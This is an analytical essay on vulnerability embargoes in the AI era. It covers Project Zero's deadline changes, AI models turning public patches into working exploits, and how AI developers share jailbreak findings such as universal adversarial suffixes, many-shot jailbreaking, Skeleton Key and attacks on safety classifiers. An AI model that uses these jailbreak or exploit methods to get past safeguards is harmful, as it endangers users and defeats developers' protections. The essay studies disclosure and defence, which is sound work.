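Google's Project Zero has the longest public record on embargo length. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors set the disclosure date for over a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team then introduced a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws it reported within the deadline or a short grace period. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often.

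Project Zero is judging its own policy here, and it has no comparison group. Vendors might have sped up anyway, and the two it singles out are presumably its best examples. But vendors do seem to work to the deadline. In 2015, Project Zero began allowing an extra 14 days to vendors who committed to finishing within them. Of the 1,927 flaws in its figures from then on, 298 had no fix on day 90, and vendors fixed 238 of those in the following two weeks.

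The team has changed its rule several times since, each time based on a guess about what vendors respond to. Until 2019, it published the details after 90 days or once the vendor had fixed the flaw, whichever came first. As a result, when a vendor fixed a flaw quickly, attackers could also read about it sooner.

From January 2020, Project Zero waited the full 90 days before disclosing a vulnerability, even if the vendor fixed it sooner. A vendor that finished a patch on day 20 would then have 70 days to get it onto people's machines. Willis (2020), announcing the change, also hoped that vendors would stop "papering over the cracks" and use the time to look for related flaws.

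A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how quickly vendors wrote patches. Vendors evidently feared publication before a fix, but the promise of a longer quiet period afterwards did little to hurry them. The team moved to a rule it called "90+30", under which it published 30 days after the fix if the vendor met the 90-day deadline, and on day 90 if the vendor didn't. Willis expected to shorten these periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022 and to keep cutting, but the rule stayed the same until November 2026.

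Project Zero next changed how much it revealed at the start. It had been finding flaws in chips and their drivers, where the company that writes the fix isn't the one that delivers it to users, so a phone maker might take months to include a patch that the chip maker had finished promptly. In July 2025, the team announced a trial in which it would keep the technical details private but say publicly, within about a week of each report, which vendor had received it, which product it concerned, and when the 90 days would run out (Willis, 2025). The phone maker could then ask the chip maker about the flaw.

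Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The risk to secrecy seems small, because people already assume that large systems contain flaws and the notices can be vague. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the trial's public list, names products as broad as Apple's "Image Frameworks", which doesn't narrow the search for a flaw much.

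On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with one it calls "Full X", where X is the number of days before disclosure. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, X starts at 90, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027, and falls to 30 on 3 January 2028. The new policy removes both the extra month after a fix and the grace period.

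The table gives the day Project Zero would publish details of three invented flaws under each rule, leaving out grace periods and other exceptions.

| Rule | Vendor fixes it on day 20 | Vendor fixes it on day 83 | Vendor never fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2019 | Day 20 | Day 83 | Day 90 |
| 2020 trial | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 90+30, from 2021 | Day 50 | Day 113 | Day 90 |
| Full 90, from November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
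| Full 60, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Full 30, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

For now, Project Zero has returned to its 2020 rule. A vendor that fixes a flaw within 60 days gets a longer embargo than it did under 90+30. Embargoes will shorten in 2027 and 2028, when Project Zero will publish the details weeks before a vendor that needs 83 days has its fix ready.

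Exceptions should remain rare. By July 2025, the team had extended the deadline for only 10 of 2,103 flaws, including Spectre and Meltdown. It says hardware flaws may still get extra time.

### What AI does to a secret

Project Zero attributes the change to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which have become good at reading and attacking code. The models let more people find a given flaw, make it faster to turn a patch into a working attack, and uncover far more flaws than anyone used to handle. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year.

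Most of the evidence on rediscovery is indirect. Google's main bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. This figure is a count, not a rate, so some of the rise may come from people sending in more reports of every kind. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but the part of its announcement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* gives no figure.

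The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw that let anyone get goods from an online shop for free. The shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

In the model, risk depends on the rate of rediscovery multiplied by the time, so cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 offsets only a threefold rise in the rate. If the rate had risen fifteenfold from 15% a year (an assumption, since Google's duplicates don't establish it), the chance of rediscovery would be about 45% in 90 days and 18% in 30. A flaw like the one in Anand's shop, which ten other people find in six weeks, has less than one chance in a thousand of staying private for 30 days. No deadline that vendors would recognise as one is short enough to protect it, so the only remedy is to fix it in a day or two.

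In 2026 an embargo on a Linux flaw called "Dirty Frag" failed even though it was meant to last only five days. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, had agreed on the delay with the groups that package Linux for users so that they could prepare patches together. The Decoder reports that within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. None of the groups had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaw.

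At a rediscovery rate of 15% a year, a flaw has a 99.8% chance of staying secret for five days. Either Kim was extraordinarily unlucky or that rate was far too low for this flaw. One reason may be that a week earlier, another team had published a serious Linux flaw called "Copy Fail", which it had found with a one-hour AI scan. News like that tends to send people looking for similar flaws, and those with capable models can search quickly. If that happened here, the risk of rediscovery was highest in the week Kim needed the flaw to stay secret. A coordinator could reasonably treat the publication of a related flaw as a reason to shorten any embargo already running.

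The evidence on patches is firmer because it comes from measurements by Anthropic's security researchers. Attackers have always been able to work out a flaw by comparing a program's code before and after a patch, but this used to take skilled people days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work a model can do alone, using 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. Each model got the public change to the code, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access or description of the flaw.

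The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, crashed the unpatched engine using 14 of the 18 flaws. For 8 of those, it also built an attack that ran arbitrary code. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours.

The same model produced 8 attacks from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, which should have been harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Each attack gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine and cost about $2,000 in computing fees. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model could trigger 13 of those 14.

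The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, and an attack on a real user would need further steps to get past the browser's other protections. Anthropic also sells the models, though its report that its public models could also build some exploits with the safeguards off was not flattering to the company. The successes are unlikely to be flukes, because the attacks also had to fail against the patched version.

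The most important finding for embargoes is that a fix can become public before users can install it. Mozilla puts a fix into its public code before it ships the new browser, and the median gap for the flaws in the test was 19 days. In one case, the model would have had a working attack 18 days before users could get the update. Outsiders needed weeks to work out Meltdown from the public Linux patches, but a model can now sometimes turn a public fix into a working attack in about an hour.

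### The new deadlines compared

Anthropic announced a shorter embargo on 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero did. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. These limits apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and the old 90-day limit remains in force until then. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and if a vendor hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic says it will agree on a timetable with the vendor for software that is slow to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

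The two policies disagree about whether severity should change the deadline. Project Zero says it shouldn't, arguing that severity affects the damage a flaw does and not the chance that attackers find it. But the expected harm from waiting is the chance of discovery times the damage, so a severe flaw justifies a shorter deadline even if it is no easier to find. A better argument, specific to Project Zero's circumstances, is that it reports only serious flaws anyway and can't spend its time negotiating over ratings.

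Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about when to publish full technical details after a fix. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days once a patch is available, to give users time to install it. Project Zero thinks the delay protects nobody, because attackers can already locate the flaw from the patch, and that it may give users a false sense of secrecy.

The experiments by Xiao and colleagues largely support Project Zero, but the best model failed to build a working attack for 10 of the 18 Firefox patches. Publishing a full explanation would presumably help attackers exploit some of those 10, and it would also help attackers who can't afford the best model. Waiting a few weeks to publish therefore still adds a little safety, but in the meantime defenders have to decide how urgent an update is without knowing what it fixes.

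GNOME, a Linux desktop system that depends largely on volunteers, shortened its embargo from 90 days to 30 for reports received from 1 August 2026. Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026) quotes Michael Catanzaro, who handles GNOME's security reports, as saying that 30 days would probably suit the project better even without AI. Its developers tend to fix a valid flaw within a few weeks or leave it until the deadline. For a project like that, the last 60 days of a 90-day embargo added risk without any benefit.

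The Linux kernel developers went further and chose to disclose reports immediately if they appear to come from AI, reasoning that attackers probably know of any flaw an AI can find. That reasoning is fairly good for a flaw that a cheap model finds in an hour, but weaker for one that took the most capable model available and a large budget. Catanzaro thought the rule was too harsh on developers, who could feel pressure to rush a fix.

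OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In June 2025, its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* left timelines open-ended by default for flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, though OpenAI reserved the right to publish if it saw a public interest in doing so. It expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix well. This is a sensible point about the work involved, but it ignores the risk that others will find the same flaws in the meantime. Open-ended timelines also recreate the arrangement that Project Zero's researchers gave up on, in which vendors faced no consequences for failing to act.

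### Can maintainers keep up?

Whether 30 days is better than 90 depends mostly on how many vendors will miss the shorter deadline. The hypothetical flaw described earlier poses 1 unit of danger a week while it is secret and 10 units a week once it is public and unpatched. If a vendor would patch it in 8 weeks under a 90-day deadline but in 4 weeks under a 30-day one, the shorter deadline halves the danger before the patch, from 8 units to 4.

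But some vendors can't take less than 8 weeks. When the finder publishes on day 30, these vendors' users spend almost 4 weeks exposed to a public flaw, which brings the total to about 41 units. With these figures, the 30-day deadline does more good than harm only if fewer than about 11% of vendors miss it.

Now suppose that AI has made rediscovery so common that a secret flaw poses 4 units of harm a week. Waiting then does much more harm, and the 30-day deadline is better as long as fewer than about 42% of vendors miss it. The best argument for the new policies is that they can reduce total harm even if they leave more flaws public and unfixed, provided that rediscovery has risen a lot.

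In Project Zero's record, 298 flaws, or 15% of the total, had no fix on day 90. The old rules gave vendors the grace period, and only 3% of all flaws became public unfixed. If vendors had behaved the same way, a strict 90-day limit would have exposed all 15%, and a strict 30-day limit would have exposed more.

However, vendors who know there is no grace period will plan for its absence, and Project Zero's recent experience has been much better than its average. Natalie Silvanovich, one of its engineers, wrote that in 2026 every flaw the team reported to a volunteer-run project had a fix in less than 30 days, except one that took 31.

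If AI has made secret flaws more dangerous, it has also made published, unfixed flaws more dangerous. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm, because the details usually covered only one part of an attack and anyone with the skill to build the rest could have found another flaw without help. That was plausible when building the rest took expert labour. It is much less plausible if a model can do a lot of the work for a few thousand dollars, and Project Zero cites this same development as its reason for hurrying.

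Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also said a harsh deadline could push them to fix Project Zero's reports before more severe ones from other people, and that some vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year. This made the change less sudden, but it didn't remove the pressure to fix less severe flaws first. That problem gets worse as more finders set their own deadlines, because if every report has a 30-day deadline, a vendor can't use the deadline to decide which to fix first.

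The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thinks the people who maintain software "are just going to burn out and give up." ITPro reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Volunteers who maintain software alongside a day job don't have the staff that lets Microsoft handle such an increase.

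Many of the reports are also invalid. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty programme for its open-source software. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Someone has to read each invalid report before discarding it, while the deadlines on valid reports still in the queue keep running.

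Anthropic's figures are the most revealing because most of its reports describe real flaws. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629, or 12% of those reported. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94% as valid, although Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without that check.

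Silvanovich's nearly perfect record and Anthropic's 12% aren't strictly comparable. The 12% isn't the share of reports that met a deadline, and it isn't the share that maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports were recent and patches lag behind reports. Still, the gap is large enough to matter. A project that can deal with one well-prepared report from Project Zero in a month may not manage a dozen that arrive together, along with reports from everyone else's models.

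One of Anthropic's reasons for shorter deadlines is that AI might help fix flaws as well as find them, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can. The evidence so far is mixed. TechRadar reports that researchers at the security company 1Password tested AI-written patches and found that about half left at least one way to exploit the flaw. The results improved when the models had more background about the software. A maintainer who accepts such a patch without checking it carefully could meet the deadline but leave users exposed, which is the kind of hasty repair Willis complained about in 2020.

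Anthropic has already found its deadlines hard to keep. Its dashboard has a ledger that lists each flaw as a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but it lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The ledger also gives dates, so outsiders can see roughly when each embargo is due to end. In June 2026 VulnCheck noticed that 10 findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, when Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines, it also gave maintainers another 30 days on the serious flaws that were already overdue.

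This was inconsistent but probably right. A deadline can push a vendor that could fix a flaw and hasn't bothered, but it doesn't help a maintainer who is already working through reports as fast as possible. Publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws at once would mainly harm that maintainer's users. For finders who use AI at this scale, the number of reports they send matters at least as much as the number of days they allow. Anthropic accepts this in principle, and its policy includes a promise to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large batches.

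Someone must be available to agree to an embargo. Catanzaro, who had tracked GNOME's security reports since 2020, planned to stop taking new ones on 1 November 2026. Nobody else was doing the job when he announced this, and he offered to train a successor.

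## How do AI developers share jailbreak findings with one another before publishing?

Large AI developers, unlike many volunteer projects, have staff who can answer a security report. In the best-documented cases since 2023, people who found a way around a model's safeguards told at least some of the affected companies before publishing. Outsiders know about these exchanges mostly from the short disclosure statements in the finders' papers and announcements.

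### Six cases

The practice is older than ChatGPT. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 had memorised personal details, including one person's full name, address and phone number. The researchers reported this to OpenAI, but GPT-2 was already available online.

Six later cases are better documented. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) described automated jailbreaks that were developed on open-weight models and also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. That November, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reported a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) described an attack that recovered some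 of the parameters of two OpenAI models for under $20 in queries. Stealing parameters isn't a jailbreak, but several companies were running vulnerable services, so the researchers also had to decide whom to tell.

Two companies then announced jailbreaks that affected their competitors' models as well as their own. Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking* in April 2024, and Microsoft published *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* that June. Security Boulevard covered Microsoft's announcement the same month in *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models*. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety classifiers. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),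 a government body that tests AI models.

In the table, "not stated" means that the finders' disclosure statement doesn't mention the matter.

| Case | Who heard first | Notice | Withheld | What recipients changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Less than a week | Some of the working attacks | No specific change announced |
| Nasr and colleagues, November 2023 | OpenAI, and the developers of the other models studied | 90 days for OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
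| Carlini and colleagues, March 2024 | All services they knew to be vulnerable, and several others | Not stated | The stolen OpenAI parameters, which they deleted | OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Other AI developers and some academics | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, June 2024 | The affected vendors | Not stated, but under three months | Not stated | Not stated |
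| Davies and colleagues, February 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably several weeks | Code, attack text and some details of the method | Both built specific defences |

### How much notice, and how much detail

Zou and colleagues published on a Thursday. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they had told the three companies "earlier in the week", so the companies had a few days' notice at most. That was enough time to block the specific attacks printed in the paper, which the researchers expected to stop working, but not to defend against the method. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution" and that anyone could quickly make as many of these attacks as they liked.

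If nobody knows how to fix a flaw, a 90-day embargo mostly delays the warning. Zou and colleagues also argued that their techniques were simple, had appeared in similar forms before, and would have occurred to any dedicated team. They judged the extra harm from publishing to be small "for the time being" because many hand-made jailbreaks were already circulating, but they expected the risk to grow as companies gave models more autonomy. By that reasoning, the case for publishing a similar finding in full would be weaker if it concerned a more capable model.

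Nasr and colleagues followed software security practice most closely, giving OpenAI the standard 90 days before publishing. But they found the flaw on 11 July 2023 and did not tell OpenAI until 30 August, 50 days later. In early August, several other researchers independently discovered the underlying trick, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, though none of them realised that the odd text coming out of ChatGPT was training data.

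The trick was already partly public, so the embargo mainly kept its significance secret. Nasr and colleagues hadn't recognised the training data at first either, so they probably spent some of the 50 days working out what they had found. Still, warning OpenAI early that something strange was happening would have had little downside for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the 2026 attack before publication, probably several weeks before. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the Institute's help. A company that confirms a report before acting on it could therefore have used up most of the notice.

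Microsoft did not say how long before publication it shared its findings, but it tested other companies' models in April and May 2024 and published in June. One of its executives, Mark Russinovich, had also briefly covered the technique, under another name, in a conference talk. Anthropic gave no dates for its briefings.

Finders seem to withhold more technical detail than they used to. Anthropic published the full details of its 2024 jailbreak in a paper and gave four reasons. It hoped that other researchers would help find a fix, and it wanted to encourage companies to share such findings openly. It thought others would soon discover the jailbreak, if they hadn't already. It also didn't believe that models at the time posed "truly catastrophic risks", though it said future ones might.

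Davies and colleagues tested their 2025 attacks with questions about the misuse of biology, and they withheld the code, the attack text for the two companies' systems and some of the methods that made the attack efficient. Anthropic's last reason was bound to stop applying eventually, and the Institute's decision to withhold this material is what you'd expect once it had. Still, two cases are too few to show a trend, and a government institute may be more cautious than a company.

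### What the recipients did

Carlini and colleagues provide the best evidence that advance notice can lead to a fix. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the parameters, worked with the company to confirm that the attack had succeeded, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The fix was easier because the attack relied on optional API features, which a company can restrict without retraining a model. It may also have helped that one of the researchers worked at OpenAI and many of the others at Google DeepMind.

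They also told several services that weren't vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked there. Intel disclosed more narrowly in 2017, telling only companies that could help protect users from the flaws it knew about.

The two company cases are much less informative. Anthropic reported that one of its filters cut its jailbreak's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Microsoft described the filters it had added for customers of its Azure cloud service and the changes to its Copilot assistants. Neither company reported what its competitors had done, and Microsoft wrote only that it had helped the other vendors decide on mitigations "as needed".

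Microsoft's silence about whether other developers had fixed the flaw is understandable, since it can't easily announce that a competitor has or hasn't fixed something. But in ordinary multi-party disclosure, each vendor publishes its own advisory when its fix is ready, so users of every affected product can learn whether theirs has been fixed. AI developers have no such custom for jailbreaks. Someone using Cohere's Command R Plus, one of the seven models on which Skeleton Key worked, would have learned from Microsoft that the model was vulnerable in May 2024 but not whether it still was in June.

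Vendors sometimes report their own repairs. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described flaws that AISI and its American counterpart had found in their systems, according to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025). One jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead of patching it, as CyberScoop reported. A government tester reported the flaw to Anthropic, which published an account after the repair, much as in conventional two-party disclosure. The companies have built a separate channel for telling competitors about flaws.

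### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the industry supports, launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which the Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* dates to 28 March 2025, reported that every member firm had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three categories of information:

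- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws. These include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about the people responsible and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

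The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, so its scope is narrower than these headings suggest. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear presumably doesn't qualify.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can take part in its information sharing. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also sets out nine purposes for which a recipient may use shared information, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. All nine are limited to safety and security, so a member that learns of a vulnerability in a competitor's model isn't supposed to use that information to promote its own products.

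The Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define the scope and set up legal protections, and it says the arrangement protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The agreement isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. Outsiders can't tell whether the members can enforce it or how they do so.

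Before the agreement, the Forum had tried out briefings on its members' publications. It reported that it had "facilitated responsible notification" of researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published, and about OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. The Forum doesn't name the jailbreaks, but the many-shot jailbreak was probably among them, since Anthropic briefed other developers about it in the same period. If so, the Forum was acting rather like CERT/CC, passing a finding to the affected vendors shortly before the finder published it.

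On 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had exchanged information in all three categories, including "jailbreak repositories", and had used it to improve the safety and security of their models. The Forum had also used the information to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. Its plans included a trial with companies outside the Forum and, where needed, channels to governments.

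This is more than a promise, since a repository implies that somebody handed over working attacks. But the Forum didn't say how many jailbreaks were shared, which members contributed, how long recipients took to fix them, or which safeguards improved. It also made no commitment to publish the findings later, even in outline. In May it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without naming one. That may well be true, but so far the only evidence is the word of an organisation that those firms support.

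### Why competitors share, and why they hold back

Because jailbreaks transfer between models, each developer benefits when the others share what they find. Matt Fredrikson, who worked on the 2023 attacks with Kolter, explained in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that people can learn to attack a huge closed model by studying small open ones. A developer can't prevent that by hiding how its model works. Zou and colleagues suspected that any language models trained on similar material are likely to share some of this weakness.

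Suppose six companies each find 10 transferable jailbreaks a year. If they share everything, each gives 10 and receives 50, so all of them benefit. But if one company finds 50 and the other five find 2 each, the first gives 50 and receives 10, while each of the others gives 2 and receives 58. The company with the best testers therefore receives the least. A member that withholds its findings still receives everyone else's, and under a voluntary agreement the other members can respond only if they notice. Because counts of shared findings are missing, outsiders can't tell whether all six companies are sharing or one is supplying the rest.

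Jailbreaks also transfer unevenly between models. The 2023 attacks rarely worked on Claude 2, the ChatGPT training-data attack worked on no other production model its finders tried, and GPT-4 mostly resisted Skeleton Key. A company whose model resists an attack gains nothing directly from warning a competitor about it, and might welcome the competitor's bad publicity.

A developer that shares jailbreak findings gains some protection from the consequences of another company's disaster. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, told Metz in 2023 that a run of such discoveries could lead to legislation. New laws would bind all developers, however careful, so even the best-defended one has a reason to help the others, though a weaker reason than if its own product were flawed.

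Concern for their reputation, however, discourages developers from sharing jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers like to boast about how well their models stand up to outside testers, so acknowledging a universal jailbreak is damaging. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so he has seen this firsthand. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a risk could help someone suing the company prove negligence. The same worry would apply to a warning from a competitor, because a company that receives one can no longer claim that it didn't know.

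In 2026 the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The shutdown might make companies hesitate to tell anyone about flaws in their own newest models. But it also led Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which should make it easier for companies to agree on how urgent a finding is.

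Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors and regulators can object when competitors exchange commercially sensitive information. A useful jailbreak report may contain such information, such as how a company's classifiers work or when it plans to change them. Reporting a capability of concern is more delicate, since it can reveal to a competitor what an unreleased model can do. The narrow scope and the list of permitted uses were probably needed to get six legal departments to agree. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage, or if they aren't sure what the law allows.

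Competitors probably find it easiest to share information when an outsider threatens their business. A marketing page titled *Frontier Model Forum*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. The source is weak, but if the report is right, the Forum works well enough for companies to use it when their revenue is at stake. This is little evidence of how readily they report their own jailbreaks.

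### Sharing that ends in publication, and sharing that doesn't

All six cases ended in publication, so the private period worked as an embargo. The Forum's exchange has no announced end date, and publication isn't among its nine permitted uses, though "safety research" might include it. This arrangement is closer to an NDA among competitors and doesn't meet the definition of an embargo that CERT/CC uses. The exchange can still serve as an embargo, as it apparently did when Anthropic later published the jailbreaks it had shared.

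Permanent secrecy is sometimes the right choice. A working prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions for a biological weapon would help attackers far more than the public, and the Forum is right that some material is too sensitive to release. Without a private channel, a company with such a prompt could only keep it to itself or contact competitors one at a time. The commenter on the Forum's agreement also said that a company's lawyers and press officers are more likely to approve sharing sensitive research with other developers than publishing it.

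The arrangement also carries a risk. If sharing findings inside the Forum is easier than publishing them, companies may come to share them there instead of publishing. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has done this, because the Forum doesn't publish the information needed to check.

Every participant in the Forum is a vendor, and none gains from setting a deadline that its competitors could then apply to it. CERT/CC's early system had the same weakness. In the Spectre embargo, by contrast, Google's Project Zero set a date that the chip makers had to work towards.

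Even a small group will probably leak a secret eventually. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 0.1% per party per month, six members have about a 93% chance of keeping a jailbreak secret for one year but only about a 49% chance for ten years, the same as sixty parties have for one year. Many jailbreaks will stop mattering within ten years because companies retire the models, but a general method can still work on later models.

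Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any attacks. The number of reports, the typical time to a fix and the share of findings still unresolved would be enough to show whether the exchange works. At least one member, Anthropic, has experience with this kind of reporting, since it already publishes counts and dates for the undisclosed software flaws its models find.

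### Who is left out

Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum still had six members. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, isn't a member, and neither are Mistral and Cohere. Microsoft notified Mistral and Cohere directly about Skeleton Key because their models were vulnerable. If it had relied on the Forum alone, those two companies would have learned of the jailbreak from Microsoft's blog, as DigitalOcean learned of Spectre from the news. The planned trial with non-members might close this gap for other leading developers, which the Forum intends to approach first.

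Meta, which has released open-weight models, is a member, but other open-weight developers may hear nothing, even though attackers can develop jailbreaks on their models and use them against other developers' models. Zou and colleagues' disclosure statement mentions only the companies hosting large closed models, while Nasr and colleagues told the developers of every model they studied, including the open ones. A warning would help an open-weight developer prepare its next release, even if it can't fix the copies already in circulation. The businesses that run those copies on their own computers are harder to reach because nobody has a list of them.

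Academics used to be told more about jailbreak findings; in 2024, Anthropic briefed university researchers as well as competitors. University researchers took part in most of the discoveries described here, but they can't see the Forum's repositories, so they can't check whether a reported fix works or whether an old jailbreak still transfers to a new model. They may also spend months rediscovering what six companies already know.

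*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a more open design, in which a coordination centre receives reports and sends them to subscribers to the relevant label. Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, for example, and a government agency to anything affecting cybersecurity. This would reach developers outside the Forum, but each added subscriber could leak the reports. The centre would have to verify subscribers' identities, and it would probably have to send most of them a warning without the working attack.

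## Can a jailbreak be fixed before it is published?

Warning a developer about a jailbreak helps only if the developer can act on it. During an ordinary embargo, the vendor writes a patch. AI developers have no exact equivalent for a jailbreak, but they have several partial remedies, which differ in how fast they work, how much they block and how many harmless requests they stop.

### Four ways to respond

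A software patch usually removes the flaw, and a tester can confirm this by running the exploit against the new version. Models are harder to judge because, as Cattell and colleagues put it, they lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. They give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly useless but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth acting on.

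The table compares a patch with the four main responses to a jailbreak. The entries for retraining, accounts and monitoring are estimates because developers publish few figures for them.

| Response | Time needed | What it blocks | How to check it | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Often weeks, plus the patch gap | The flaw itself | Run the exploit again | None |
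| Updating a safety classifier | Days to weeks | The reported technique and often its variants | Repeat the attack and its variants many times, then test ordinary requests | More at first, fewer after tuning |
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Possibly a whole class | The same, plus tests of the model's other abilities | Hard to predict |
| Restricting accounts | Minutes, once the developer knows whom to restrict | One user, or everyone without approval | Watch for the user's return | All requests from people wrongly locked out |
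| Monitoring | Continuous, but after the answer | Nothing directly | Plant known jailbreaks and count the catches | None |

Updating a safety classifier is the closest thing to a patch. The developer trains the classifier on examples of the jailbreak and releases the new version to all users. Within 18 days of the US government's order on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had a classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

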